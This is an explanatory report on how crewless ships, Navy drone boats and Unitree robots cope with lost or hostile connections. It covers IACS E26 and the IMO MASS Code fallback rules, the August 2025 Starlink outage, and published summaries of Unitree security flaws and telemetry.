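| Local control (4.4.2) | Backup controls beside the machinery, including their screens and buttons, without help from the main control system | How the design protects these controls from attacks on connected systems | Disconnect every network from the local controls, then operate them |
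| Network isolation (4.4.3) | A way to cut all network traffic into or out of a zone | How to isolate each zone, what effects this has, and proof that its systems don't rely on data from internet-protocol networks outside it | Disconnect every network that crosses the zone's boundary and show that the zone still works adequately |
| Fallback to a minimal risk condition (4.4.4) | A system that an attack has impaired brings itself to a stable, stopped condition | The safe state for each control function | Attack the system, at least by flooding it with traffic, and show that it responds safely |

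SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, already required local controls so that an engineer standing next to the machinery could run it if the bridge controls failed. E26 extends this idea to cyberattacks, so malicious software on the bridge should not be able to stop an engineer from starting a pump by hand. Unplugging all the network cables is a convincing way to check this.

Network isolation resembles the island mode in industrial standards, but it is mandatory for every ship within E26's scope. The crew might use a physical switch or unplug a marked cable. The design evidence mentions only internet-protocol networks, so a zone could perhaps still depend on an older serial cable or an electrical contact. E26 also calls for designers to identify any data a system would lack in isolation and provide a substitute. It doesn't define "adequate operational functionality" or specify how long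 isolation must last. A ten-minute test at the quay would prove much less than a day-long test at sea, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the test plan the classification society approves.

The "stopped condition" in the fallback requirement applies to the affected computer system, and the ship itself may need to keep moving. Stopping a cargo pump is usually safe, but a steering controller that stops could leave the rudder hard over, so E26 also allows control to pass to another system or a person. One way to pass the test is to keep essential services, such as propulsion and steering, supplied throughout the attack. The owner's response plan must also give priority to measures that involve neither a shutdown nor a switch to local control.

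The classification society may let the shipyard skip all three tests on the finished ship if the supplier passed them during certification of the individual system. This is reasonable for a single controller, but it is a weakness for a zone containing equipment from four suppliers, which may operate together for the first time on board. After delivery, the owner has to repeat the tests only when renewing the ship's classification certificate, and only if the systems have changed.

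### The Code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if people aboard handle the rest. The Code is not mandatory, and nearly every clause uses "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organization expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the Code and report what goes wrong.

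The Code uses "connectivity" to mean the ability of the ship's systems and its remote operations centre to connect to a communication network. The Code's other terms depend on the operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and under what limits. The envelope includes the areas where the ship sails, the weather it can handle and the communications coverage it needs.

If one of a crewless ship's two satellite links fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, it is in a degraded state, a departure from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state. If it can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. It is in an unsafe state if it is outside the envelope and has not reached a fallback state, or if it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident.

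Losing the shore link entirely can fall under any of these terms. A designer might write an envelope that allows six hours without contact in the open ocean but none in a harbour. Losing the link would then be a degraded state at sea, but in a harbour it would be a reason to enter a fallback state. How much a ship depends on its link is therefore partly a design choice, as it was with the robotaxis, but for ships a public authority has to review and accept the envelope before the ship enters service. That authority is the flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship.

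### What should happen when the link to shore fails

The Code's first measures are meant to make connection failures rare. The connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the ship should send its most important data first when capacity falls. Designers should set separate requirements for each phase of a voyage, since a ship entering port needs a faster and steadier link than one in mid-ocean. For data security, the Code refers to E26 and to IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026), which the committee that adopted the Code revised at the same meeting.

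The ship should have measures ready in case the link fails, including entering a fallback state "when necessary". The Code doesn't prescribe that state, so stopping, anchoring and sailing to a safe area could all qualify if the risk assessment supports them. Each fallback state should be testable, should avoid harm to people, other ships and the sea, and should not create an intolerable risk. Some ships should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The engines and power supply should tolerate the loss of the link, and the ship should be able to drop its anchor without a human command. If the fallback state fails, the ship moves to a contingency plan.

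A ship entering a fallback state should also be able to notify its remote operators. If a failed link caused the fallback, the ship needs another channel to do this, so designers would be wise to include a low-speed backup radio that can carry at least a short status message.

The Code is stricter about attacks. Its general clause on cybersecurity is a single sentence about reducing risks and preventing unauthorized access, but its chapter on maritime security is more detailed. If someone compromises the remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should safely shut down the centre's communications with the ship and its control over the ship. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless another location, possibly the ship itself, can take control. The centre should reconnect only after someone has verified that it is secure. If a security incident cuts off communication, the ship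 should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communication and control return.

A ship should always enter a fallback state after an attack, but after an ordinary failure it does so only if it has to. Often it cannot tell the two apart, because a jammer and a broken antenna can both stop signals from the shore reaching it. Treating every unexplained loss of contact as an attack would be cautious, but the ship would then interrupt its voyage for many harmless faults. It might help for the ship to wait a few minutes while it checks its own equipment and tries the backup link.

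A ship could also have to stay in a fallback state for days until secure communication returns. The Code calls for a power supply that can support this, but it sets no minimum duration beyond the hours SOLAS already requires for emergency power.

The Code's chapter on navigation requires a way to override the autonomous system from any place where someone can control navigation. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. If no one is aboard, the only such place may be ashore, so losing the link would also mean losing the override. Elsewhere, the Code says operators should "always" be able to take over. No radio link can guarantee this, so the ship's fallback state has to cover the times when they can't.

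The chapter on remote operations requires that a failure at the remote operations centre not put the ship in an unsafe state. It also allows only one location to have control at a time, which prevents two operators from giving conflicting orders but makes it harder for a second centre to take over in an emergency. If the first centre loses contact while it has control, the ship needs a rule for releasing control without that centre's consent, and another for rejecting that centre's orders if it reconnects.

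The ship's safety certificate comes with a record that lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the order of priority if there are several. An inspector can use it to see what the ship is supposed to do when it loses contact. Nothing comparable is public for Baidu's or Waymo's cars. The ship's approval process also requires full-scale tests, which simulation should not replace.

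### Whether the two sets of rules fit together

Much of E26 suits a crewless ship. Separate zones limit how far an attack can spread, and a system that has passed an isolation test probably needs less support from shore. But IACS describes independent local control as "a fundamental principle for manned vessels", and several of E26's requirements are written for ships with somebody on board.

E26 conflicts most clearly with running a ship with no one aboard in its rule on remote access. Nobody may connect to a control system from outside until a responsible role on board has explicitly accepted the connection. The word "role" might include software, but the test before delivery refers to responsible personnel on board. A technician could accept the connection before the ship leaves port with no one aboard. If the link then dropped in mid-ocean, a strict reading would require someone on board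 to accept the new connection, and the ship could not regain contact.

On a crewed ship, an engineer can isolate the control systems by turning a switch or pulling a cable, then reconnect them when the danger has passed. If a remote operator sends the order to isolate a crewless ship, the same order may cut off the operator. The switch on a crewless ship therefore has to work automatically or through a separate radio channel, and that channel must not give an attacker an easy way to disable the ship.

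A new switch alone would not give a crewless ship local control. E26 requires navigation and machinery to be in separate zones, each of which must work when its network connections are down. This is enough on a crewed ship, because the officer on the bridge can telephone the engine room and ask for half speed. If a crewless ship isolated both zones, its navigation computer and engine could both be working with no way for the computer to control the engine. The ship would then drift, even though each zone would pass its test.

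Designers could avoid this by having the switch separate the communications zone from everything else, leaving the navigation computer connected to the engine and rudder. They could also add a simple wired link between navigation and machinery, separate from the main network. A second, independent computer could take the engineer's place at the local controls, but it would need protection from whatever had disabled the first.

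E26 lets classification societies give special consideration, case by case, to local control systems "with different concepts". E27, the companion rule for individual systems, allows a substitute for a missing security function, so a society could probably accept another way of approving remote connections, such as a second cryptographic key held by a separate centre. Each owner has to negotiate these exceptions. A ship with two or three people aboard can follow both sets of rules almost as written.

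### A crewless cargo ship in a busy strait

The figures in this example are invented. A 150-metre cargo ship with nobody aboard is sailing at 12 knots through a strait, in the middle of a traffic lane 2 nautical miles wide. The water is 60 metres deep. A 2-knot current runs diagonally across the lane, pushing ships sideways at 1 knot. At 2 am both satellite links fail, but the engine, rudder, sensors and collision-avoidance software still work.

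Losing outside communications would hardly affect a ship with a crew. The officer on watch would report the fault and carry on. A crewless ship has four basic options.

**Stopping.** IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 of its own lengths to stop with the engine at full astern:

15 × 150 m = 2,250 metres

Once the ship has stopped, the sideways current carries it 1 mile to the edge of the lane in an hour. It then drifts into oncoming traffic or towards shallow water, depending on the direction of the current. It can restart its engine to avoid a collision, but then it is no longer stopped.

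To anchor in water 60 metres deep, the ship lets out 300 metres of chain, five times the depth. Counting its own length, it then swings around the anchor in a circle about 900 metres across, about a quarter of the width of the 3,700-metre traffic lane. The international collision regulations require ships to avoid anchoring in a traffic lane as far as practicable, and an anchor dropped in the wrong place can tear up a cable on the seabed.

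The ship could hold its position by pointing its bow into the current and moving through the water at 2 knots. Offshore supply vessels do this well with extra thrusters, but a cargo ship with one propeller steers badly at such a low speed because little water flows past its rudder. Other ships would also have to go around it all night.

**Continuing.** Suppose there is a designated waiting area outside the strait, 16 miles ahead, where the water is 30 metres deep and the ship may anchor. At 8 knots it gets there in:

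16 ÷ 8 = 2 hours

Slowing the ship from 12 knots gives its software more time to react, but more vessels will overtake it. During those two hours nobody ashore can correct a mistake or order the ship to stop.

| Option | What the ship needs | Main danger | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Engine power to lose speed | Drifting out of the lane | To avoid an immediate collision |
| Anchor | A working anchor, suitable depth and seabed | Blocking the lane, damaging cables | When the engine has failed and the ship is drifting towards rocks |
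| Hold position | Thrusters, an accurate position, fuel | Losing control in the current, obstructing others | On ships with the right equipment, outside the main traffic |
| Continue to a waiting area | Full navigation and collision avoidance on board | Two hours without human correction | When only the shore link has failed |

Continuing to the waiting area and anchoring there seems clearly best in this case. The ship was already steering itself, and the lane is safer if traffic keeps moving. IMO's Code allows this, provided that the designers defined it in advance as a fallback state and the risk assessment supports it. With the plan defined this way, the ship could also use it after an attack on the shore centre.

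If the attacker may have reached the navigation system itself, the ship should probably leave the lane by the shortest safe route and anchor, using a separate controller if it has one. A ship that continues for two hours under corrupted software with no working override is far more dangerous than one at anchor. However, the ship needs some way to detect the intrusion, and that detection may be wrong.

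A ship that continues also cannot answer a nearby captain who radios to ask which way it intends to turn, because its remote operators normally speak through the ship's own radio and can no longer reach it. The ship could broadcast a recorded message that it has lost contact with its operators and is proceeding to the waiting area. It could not show the two red lights of a vessel "not under command", because the collision regulations reserve that signal for ships that cannot manoeuvre as required.

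### Signals a ship must keep exchanging

An owner could not run an autonomous ship with an air gap on an international voyage, even if they trusted its software completely. SOLAS requires most cargo ships to send and receive several kinds of radio signal, and the Code does not exempt autonomous ships.

| Signal | What it does | What total isolation would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system (AIS) | Broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while under way, and receives the same from others | Nearby ships and shore stations would have to rely on radar and sight |
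| Distress and safety radio | Sends distress alerts to shore by at least two independent means, and receives alerts and warnings | The ship could neither call for help nor hear others calling |
| Bridge-to-bridge voice radio | Lets ships talk to one another and to traffic controllers | Nobody could ask the ship what it intended to do |
| Long-range identification and tracking | Reports identity and position by satellite, normally every six hours | Governments would lose track of the ship in the open ocean |

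As an exception, a captain may switch off AIS when broadcasting would endanger the ship, for instance in waters with pirates, but doing so in the strait would be reckless.

None of these signals depends on the manufacturer's servers or the remote-command link. AIS and voice radio work directly between ships. An owner can therefore cut the command link and keep the required radios, which makes a ship easier to isolate than a driverless taxi in Germany, where the law requires the command link. The long-range reports and some distress messages travel by satellite, often through the same terminal as the commands, so the owner has to check which equipment carries which signals before disconnecting anything.

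The required radios still bring outside data aboard. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker could invent a ship on a collision course and make the software turn away. A one-way link from the receiver to the navigation system would keep the attacker from reaching anything else, but the false message would still get through. The software has to compare AIS with radar and cameras, and it should treat a large ship with no radar echo as suspect. A newer system called VDES adds authentication, which makes such forgeries harder. According to IMO, ships should be able to carry it as an alternative to AIS from 1 January 2028.

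Isolating a ship can also interfere with rescues at sea. A captain has a duty to help people in danger, and under the Code this duty still applies to a captain who works ashore. If the link is down, the ship may receive a distress call from a mile away with no captain able to decide how to respond. Designers could program the ship to slow down, repeat the call on other channels and stay nearby. The Code calls for a rescue plan but doesn't specify how it should work on a ship that has lost contact.

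### Satellite positioning as an open channel

A ship can still receive satellite positioning signals after its owner has cut every link to the shore. Someone can drown out these signals (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). The Code's connectivity chapter doesn't cover this channel because it deals with the link between the ship and its operations centre. E26's isolation test disconnects networks, which doesn't affect the positioning antenna.

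On 10 May 2025 the crewed container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward attributed the grounding to suspected jamming of satellite positioning, because the position the ship broadcast had been jumping around in a way typical of interference. This is good evidence of interference in the area, but it doesn't show what the officers on the bridge saw, or why they didn't notice the error in time from radar or the depth of the water.

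A crewless ship would depend more heavily on satellite positioning than a crewed one, and losing the signal might also cut its link to shore. Many satellite communication terminals use satellite positioning to aim their antennas, so one jammer could disable both the ship's positioning and its shore link, along with any backup link that needs the same signal.

In the strait, losing satellite positioning would make the best option riskier. The ship could estimate its position from its compass, its speed through the water and the time elapsed. But if the current were half a knot stronger than expected, the estimate would be a mile off after two hours, which is the distance from the middle of the lane to its edge. Radar, which needs no outside transmitter, could correct the error by measuring the distance to the coast. A useful sea trial would therefore cut the shore link and feed the ship a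 false position at the same time, to check that its software relies on the radar.

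## The US Navy's drone boats during the Starlink outage of August 2025

In August 2025, the US Navy lost contact with about two dozen uncrewed boats it was testing off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed. The outage halted operations for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) revealed the episode for Reuters the following April in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, using internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

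### The outage and earlier connection problems

Jeans gives only the month, but heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August. According to it-daily (2025), users began complaining that day at about 1.56 pm Eastern time (10.56 am in California), and a monitoring site logged more than 30,000 reports in the United States alone.

The Navy already had trouble with Starlink in April 2025, when it tested boats and flying drones together in California. Controlling several machines at once used so much data that the connection became unreliable. A Navy safety report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also criticized radios from Silvus and a network system from the satellite company Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent Starlink connections disrupted another series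 of tests, for reasons that weren't immediately clear.

An overloaded link is a different problem from a failed one, and the Navy can do more about it. Suppose the boats in one area share 60 megabits per second for sending data, and each sends live video at 5 megabits per second (invented figures). Twelve boats fill the link. If each boat instead sends only its position, speed, fuel level and faults, at 5 kilobits per second, 24 boats need:

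24 × 5 = 120 kilobits per second

This is one five-hundredth of the capacity. The number of boats a link can support therefore depends heavily on how closely people want to watch them. Nobody has disclosed how much of the April traffic was video.

### What the boats and their operators lost

The evidence that operators lost contact with the boats is much stronger than the evidence that the boats could no longer determine their position or steer themselves. Two accounts could suggest that the boats lost these abilities too. Jeans writes that the outage left them "bobbing" off the coast, and Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* says that it left them adrift.

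| What may have happened | Evidence | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The boats could no longer navigate | None beyond the fact that they stopped working on the test | Whether they planned their own routes, and whether they held position or drifted |
| The operators could no longer see or command the boats | Strong: operators were unable to connect | Whether another radio still carried position reports or a stop command |
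| Somebody halted the test, or the boats' own programming did | Operations stopped for almost an hour | Who or what stopped them, and whether the boats could have continued |

Starlink carries data between a boat and its operators. Satellite positioning normally comes from a separate system, and a boat's radar and cameras are on board, so a Starlink outage need not affect them. Jeans mentions no collisions or boats going off course. But a boat with working sensors may still depend on a person, or a computer ashore, for instructions on where to go next.

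The boats may have halted because they were programmed to stop when they lost contact, which the Navy could perhaps change with new software. Or test officials may have called the halt, which would have been sensible. A month earlier, one boat had stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to an earlier Reuters story carried by Dawn. Footage in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) shows the stalled boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reports that communication failures and human error also contributed to the problems in the Navy's trials.

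The collision also shows that whether a boat can stop safely depends on what the others do. If two dozen boats lose contact together and all stop, they may drift, but they won't hit each other at speed. If only some stop, the boats still moving have to detect and avoid them without help.

Neither the Navy nor SpaceX commented on Jeans's findings. The Navy could settle most of the open questions by publishing the boats' position records for that hour and their instructions for what to do if they lost contact.

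### Vessels that work alone for longer

Another uncrewed Navy boat, the T38 Devil Ray, spent eight days at sea in a trial that its maker, MARTAC, announced in May 2026. The Navy's Point Mugu test range owns and operates the 38-foot boat. Naval News' *MARTAC T38 USV Executes 192-Hour Autonomous Mission 400 NM Offshore*, which reproduces a MARTAC press release, says the boat went about 400 nautical miles offshore, where it held its assigned position and collected data. For two days it ran on one engine at a time to stay out longer. It steered around stationary and moving objects with no escort boats nearby, and met waves of up to 10 feet. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that it also returned autonomously.

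The company said that the boat completed all 192 hours without human intervention, according to Navy Leaders' *MARTAC Hails Success Of Eight-Day Devil Ray USV Mission* (2026). The article doesn't define "intervention", so it is unclear whether sending the boat a new destination would count. It also doesn't mention whether the link to shore stayed open. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a boat can run for eight days without help, but not that it can do so without contact.

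The T38's mission was also easier than managing two dozen boats close together. The boat averaged just over 4 knots for 192 hours, covering nearly 800 nautical miles, about the distance to its station and back. It seems to have spent most of the mission travelling to its station, waiting there and travelling back.

Saronic, which makes some of the boats that the Navy connects through Starlink, has tested navigation with communications off. In January 2026 it ran eight of its 24-foot Corsair boats more than 70 nautical miles offshore, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026). One held its position for five days, and the company says its boats navigated safely on long runs "even in comms-disabled environments". Saronic does not say how long the boats were disconnected or how many times operators intervened, and its operators worked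 around the clock, ashore and on support boats. The claim suggests that a Corsair could have kept navigating through an hour-long outage, but Saronic may have improved the software between the August outage and the January test.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed a larger vessel, the 180-foot USX-1 *Defiant*, to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* reports that its first ocean passage, in September 2025, covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It sailed another 1,000 nautical miles that month, and then engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. DARPA hasn't said how often people intervened. Naval Technology describes on-board software for planning routes and avoiding obstacles, which was still in final acceptance trials in 2026.

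The published trials were far shorter than a year. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives a figure of up to 90 days, and describes a new electrical system that engineers can start remotely, a job that once required a technician aboard. If the remote start needs a command from shore, the ship still can't recover from a shutdown while its link is down.

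Designers of underwater vehicles have to plan for long periods without radio, because seawater blocks most radio signals. In April 2026, Cellula Robotics announced in *Cellula’s Envoy AUV Exceeds 2,000 km Submerged on Hydrogen Fuel Cell Power* that its Envoy vehicle had stayed underwater for an entire mission. It travelled 2,023 km in 385 hours, or about 16 days, and made more than 4,000 turns and other manoeuvres, according to Workboat365's *Cellula’s Envoy AUV Achieves 2,000 km Fully Submerged*. The company doesn't report how often people intervened, and the vehicle could have received instructions while submerged, since a nearby ship can send them by sound.

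An older trial has a clearer record of outside contact. In 2024 the HUGIN Endurance, an 8-ton underwater vehicle from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, received its last navigation update 10 hours into a dive and then worked independently for the rest of a mission lasting several weeks, according to *AUV Completes Record-Breaking Multi-Week Fully Autonomous Mission* (Macey, 2024). An underwater vehicle meets far less traffic than a surface boat. These missions show that a machine can manage its own power, position and route for weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether it could cross a busy shipping lane alone.

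### What to settle before departure

All of these missions consisted mainly of tasks that people could define in advance.

| Task | Can people settle it before departure? | What a boat without a link can do |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a route or hold a position | Yes | Carry on |
| Avoid other vessels | Yes, by programming the collision rules | Carry on, with some risk in unusual situations |
| Decide when to turn back | Yes, with limits for fuel, weather and time | Return when it reaches a limit |
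| Deal with a mechanical fault | Only for faults the designers foresaw | Switch engines, slow down or head home |
| Identify an unknown vessel | Partly | Keep clear, record images and send them later |
| Change the mission | No, except for alternatives planned in advance | Finish the original mission |

To avoid an unknown vessel, a drone boat needs to know only the vessel's position, course, speed and rough type. The type matters because the collision rules treat a sailing boat differently from a cargo ship. Working out what the vessel is doing is much harder. On-board software might recognize a fishing boat, but a person may have to decide whether it is fishing, has broken down or needs rescuing. That person can also telephone the coastguard or check whether the owner has reported it missing.

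Changing the mission needs a link because the news that makes the change necessary often reaches people ashore after the boat has left, and better software on the boat can't supply it. *What Makes Autosub Long Range Unique?*, from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, describes the centre's civilian underwater vehicle, which sends data home by satellite. Scientists can adapt its mission if they see something interesting. If the link failed, the vehicle could still carry out its original survey, but the scientists couldn't redirect it to look more closely.

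Many decisions can wait, so the length of the outage matters as much as the type of task. A seabed survey loses almost nothing in an hour without contact. But if a boat's job is to report passing ships as they appear, its operators lose an hour of reports even if it navigates perfectly. On the broad reading of "essential function", which includes availability for the task, this boat has failed, although it is in no danger.

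People can also hand over decisions gradually. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) describes two deployments of slow underwater vehicles with only intermittent communication, which together lasted over three months and covered more than 1,000 km. Once the researchers trusted their planning software, they at first let it pilot the gliders only during working hours, and human pilots took over at other times. By the start of a later deployment, the pilots were comfortable just checking on it regularly. This seems a sensible way to find out which decisions still need a person, since somebody was presumably available during working hours to notice a mistake.

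### Whether a second link solves the problem

According to Futurism, Starlink's website advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, which allows for almost nine hours of downtime a year. An outage in July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours and the one in August lasted an hour, so together they fall within that limit. The Navy should therefore expect outages like these even when the service performs as advertised.

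A second link helps a great deal if it fails independently. If each link is down 0.1% of the time, both are down together for:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year

But if a tenth of each link's downtime comes from a fault that disables both, that fault alone disables both links for 0.01% of the year, and the total time both are down rises to about 53 minutes. Nearly all of that time comes from the shared fault, so adding a third link with the same weakness would barely help.

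SpaceX had not explained the August outage when it-daily reported on it that day. It blamed the July outage on key internal software that runs its core network, according to Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025). Thousands of working satellites are of little use if they all depend on software that fails, much as Baidu's cars may all have depended on one server. ABI Research's *When the Sky Went Dark* reports that Starshield, SpaceX's military service, also went offline in July, so a Navy boat with both services would probably have had no independent backup.

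Using a second company would reduce this risk. It would also protect the Navy if a supplier withdrew its service. Jeans recalls an earlier Reuters report that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had unexpectedly switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops. But the April tests also had trouble with Silvus and Viasat equipment, so having several suppliers would not guarantee reliable communications. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its broad network. She didn't say whether the boats had a working alternative to Starlink in August.

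The boat must also detect when to switch links. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) found that some terminals briefly connected during the July outage but lost much of their data before failing completely. A boat that only checks whether it has a connection might keep returning to the bad link. Checking for a heartbeat signal from the operators' own control system would be a better test.

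A slow backup link could carry position reports and a stop command, but not live video. Each extra link gives an intruder another way in, so it needs the same protection as the main one.

A second link makes it rarer for a boat to lose contact, but it doesn't help when the Navy chooses radio silence or an enemy jams every link. The boat still needs a safe way to continue or wait on its own. The IMO's code for civilian ships likewise calls for both a resilient connection and a fallback state.

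Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage. He may well be right if a disconnected boat keeps clear of other vessels and resumes work when the signal returns. His argument is weaker for boats that drift, especially away from a test range, where nobody may be close enough to recover them. The Navy is already starting to use its boats beyond test ranges. In *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, Seck (2026) reported in October that one of the Navy's medium-sized drone boats was deploying for the first time.

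## Unitree's robots and their hidden remote connections

Owners of robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, had to learn about some of their machines' connections from security researchers. In 2025 researchers reported an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1 robot dog, a Bluetooth flaw that could let an attack spread from robot to robot, and regular status reports from the G1 humanoid to servers in China. The G1 should still be able to walk with all its outside links closed, because the software that moves it runs on board. But its handheld controller also uses radio, so an owner who removes every radio may lose the only way to stop the robot from a distance.

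### The Go1's remote-access service

The Go1, which Unitree released in 2021, came with CloudSail, a commercial service that starts when the robot does. CloudSail creates a tunnel between two devices over the internet, even if one is behind a router that would normally block incoming connections. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), Unitree or anyone else with a valid key could use the tunnel to take complete control of a robot that was online. An intruder could also get past a company's firewall by using the Go1 to reach other devices on its network.

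Unitree first received a report of a suspected backdoor in its Go1 robot in December 2023. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the details in March 2025. In a statement to TechBullion (*Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*), Unitree called the problem a vulnerability, not a backdoor, and said hackers had illegally obtained a key managed by an outside cloud company. It said the affected service let customers control their robots remotely, that the Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it, and that very few were online. Unitree replaced the key within days, shut the service down on 29 March 2025, and said its later models had never used the service.

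Unitree and AHA! disagree about whether Unitree hid the service. Unitree points out that anyone who logs in to the robot's computer can see the files, and that an agreement on its website mentions the risks. AHA! replies, in effect, that no documentation supplied with the robot mentions the service. Whatever Unitree intended, most owners would never have looked through the files and couldn't close a channel they didn't know about.

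AHA! advises owners to disable the service on the robot itself, because Unitree could issue a new key. The shutdown makes this less urgent, but owners who rely on the shutdown are trusting Unitree not to restart the service. Disabling the service should remove only remote control over the internet, which Unitree has already ended.

### The Bluetooth flaws

A new robot needs the owner's Wi-Fi password to get online, so Unitree's phone app sends it over Bluetooth. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) traces this process in the Go2, a newer robot dog. The app asks for the robot's serial number and sends the network's name, the password and a country code. The robot then tries to join the network and reports whether it succeeded.

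On 20 September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could misuse this process to take over the robot. The flaw affects the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). All of them used the same built-in keys and didn't properly check the set-up data they received. The flaw affected so many models because their software comes from a common codebase, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1 humanoid to the list.

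The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, but later demonstrations support the warning. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, a compromised robot used short-range radio to infect another that had no network connection, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a new Bluetooth route into the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he tested the spread of an infection on only two robots in one room. This shows that an infection can pass between robots, but not how far it would spread in a warehouse.

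Unitree has handled the newer reports better. Makris and Finisterre contacted it in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. By the time Laflamme examined the G1, the Wi-Fi set-up commands required a key specific to each robot, which suggests that Unitree had replaced the shared one. However, any registered user could obtain that key through Unitree's servers, which didn't check who owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings.

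The faults in the robot's own Bluetooth software are harder to repair. The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware release fixes them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). A G1's owner can also still obtain the key to that robot.

| Flaw | Models | What an attacker needs | State of the fix, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access service (March 2025) | Go1 | A valid key, and a robot that is online | Unitree says it has shut the service down |
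| First Bluetooth flaw (September 2025) | Go2, B2, G1, H1, reportedly R1 | To be within Bluetooth range | Unitree announced fixes; the shared key seems to be gone from the G1 |
| Second Bluetooth flaw (August 2026) | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | To be within Bluetooth range | Server check added; no confirmed firmware fix |
| Local-network flaw (August 2026) | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | Access to the robot's local network | No confirmed firmware fix |

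Unitree isn't the only manufacturer with these problems. Researchers at the security company Darknavy told Yicai Global that it took them an hour to gain control of a robot dog made by Deep Robotics, a Unitree competitor (*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*).

### What the G1 sends out

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) is the most detailed study of the G1's connections. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart, examined its software and watched its network traffic. On 9 September 2025 he recorded ten minutes of outgoing messages, capturing each one just before the robot encrypted it.

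Every five minutes the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes. It contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the position of each joint, and a list of running programs. The connections began within five seconds of start-up and resumed automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent and no way to opt out.

It is less clear whether sound and pictures leave the robot. The G1 has two microphones, a depth camera and software that can stream video to the cloud, and the study's abstract says that the telemetry includes audio and visual data. But the shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues admits that their limited inspection couldn't confirm this. The amount of data also argues against it. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, which works out at:

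187,378 × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This is far too little for video, and less than an ordinary phone call needs. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but at that rate ten minutes of traffic would come to about 77 megabytes, some 400 times as much. The higher figure may be the speed of short bursts. Neither figure includes traffic to the separate server that handles conversation, so speech could still leave the robot through that connection.

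The robot's programs exchange sensor readings and commands in messages that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found to be unencrypted. They say that another device on the same local network can intercept these messages, which include sound, video and laser scans of the surroundings. Blocking the robot's reports to China would not stop someone on the same Wi-Fi from intercepting these messages.

Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's security probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot, but some of it also limits the owner's control. The robot encrypts its settings, so the owner can't easily change or delete the server addresses. If the owner shuts down the program that sends the reports, a supervising program restarts it. To stop the reports, the owner therefore has to block them on the network outside the robot.

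### What the robot loses with each channel closed

Mayoral-Vilches recommends an air gap for sensitive sites but warns that it "severely limits the robot's functionality". The study doesn't describe a test of this, so the table below lists effects inferred from the robot's design.

| Channel closed | What the owner probably loses | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
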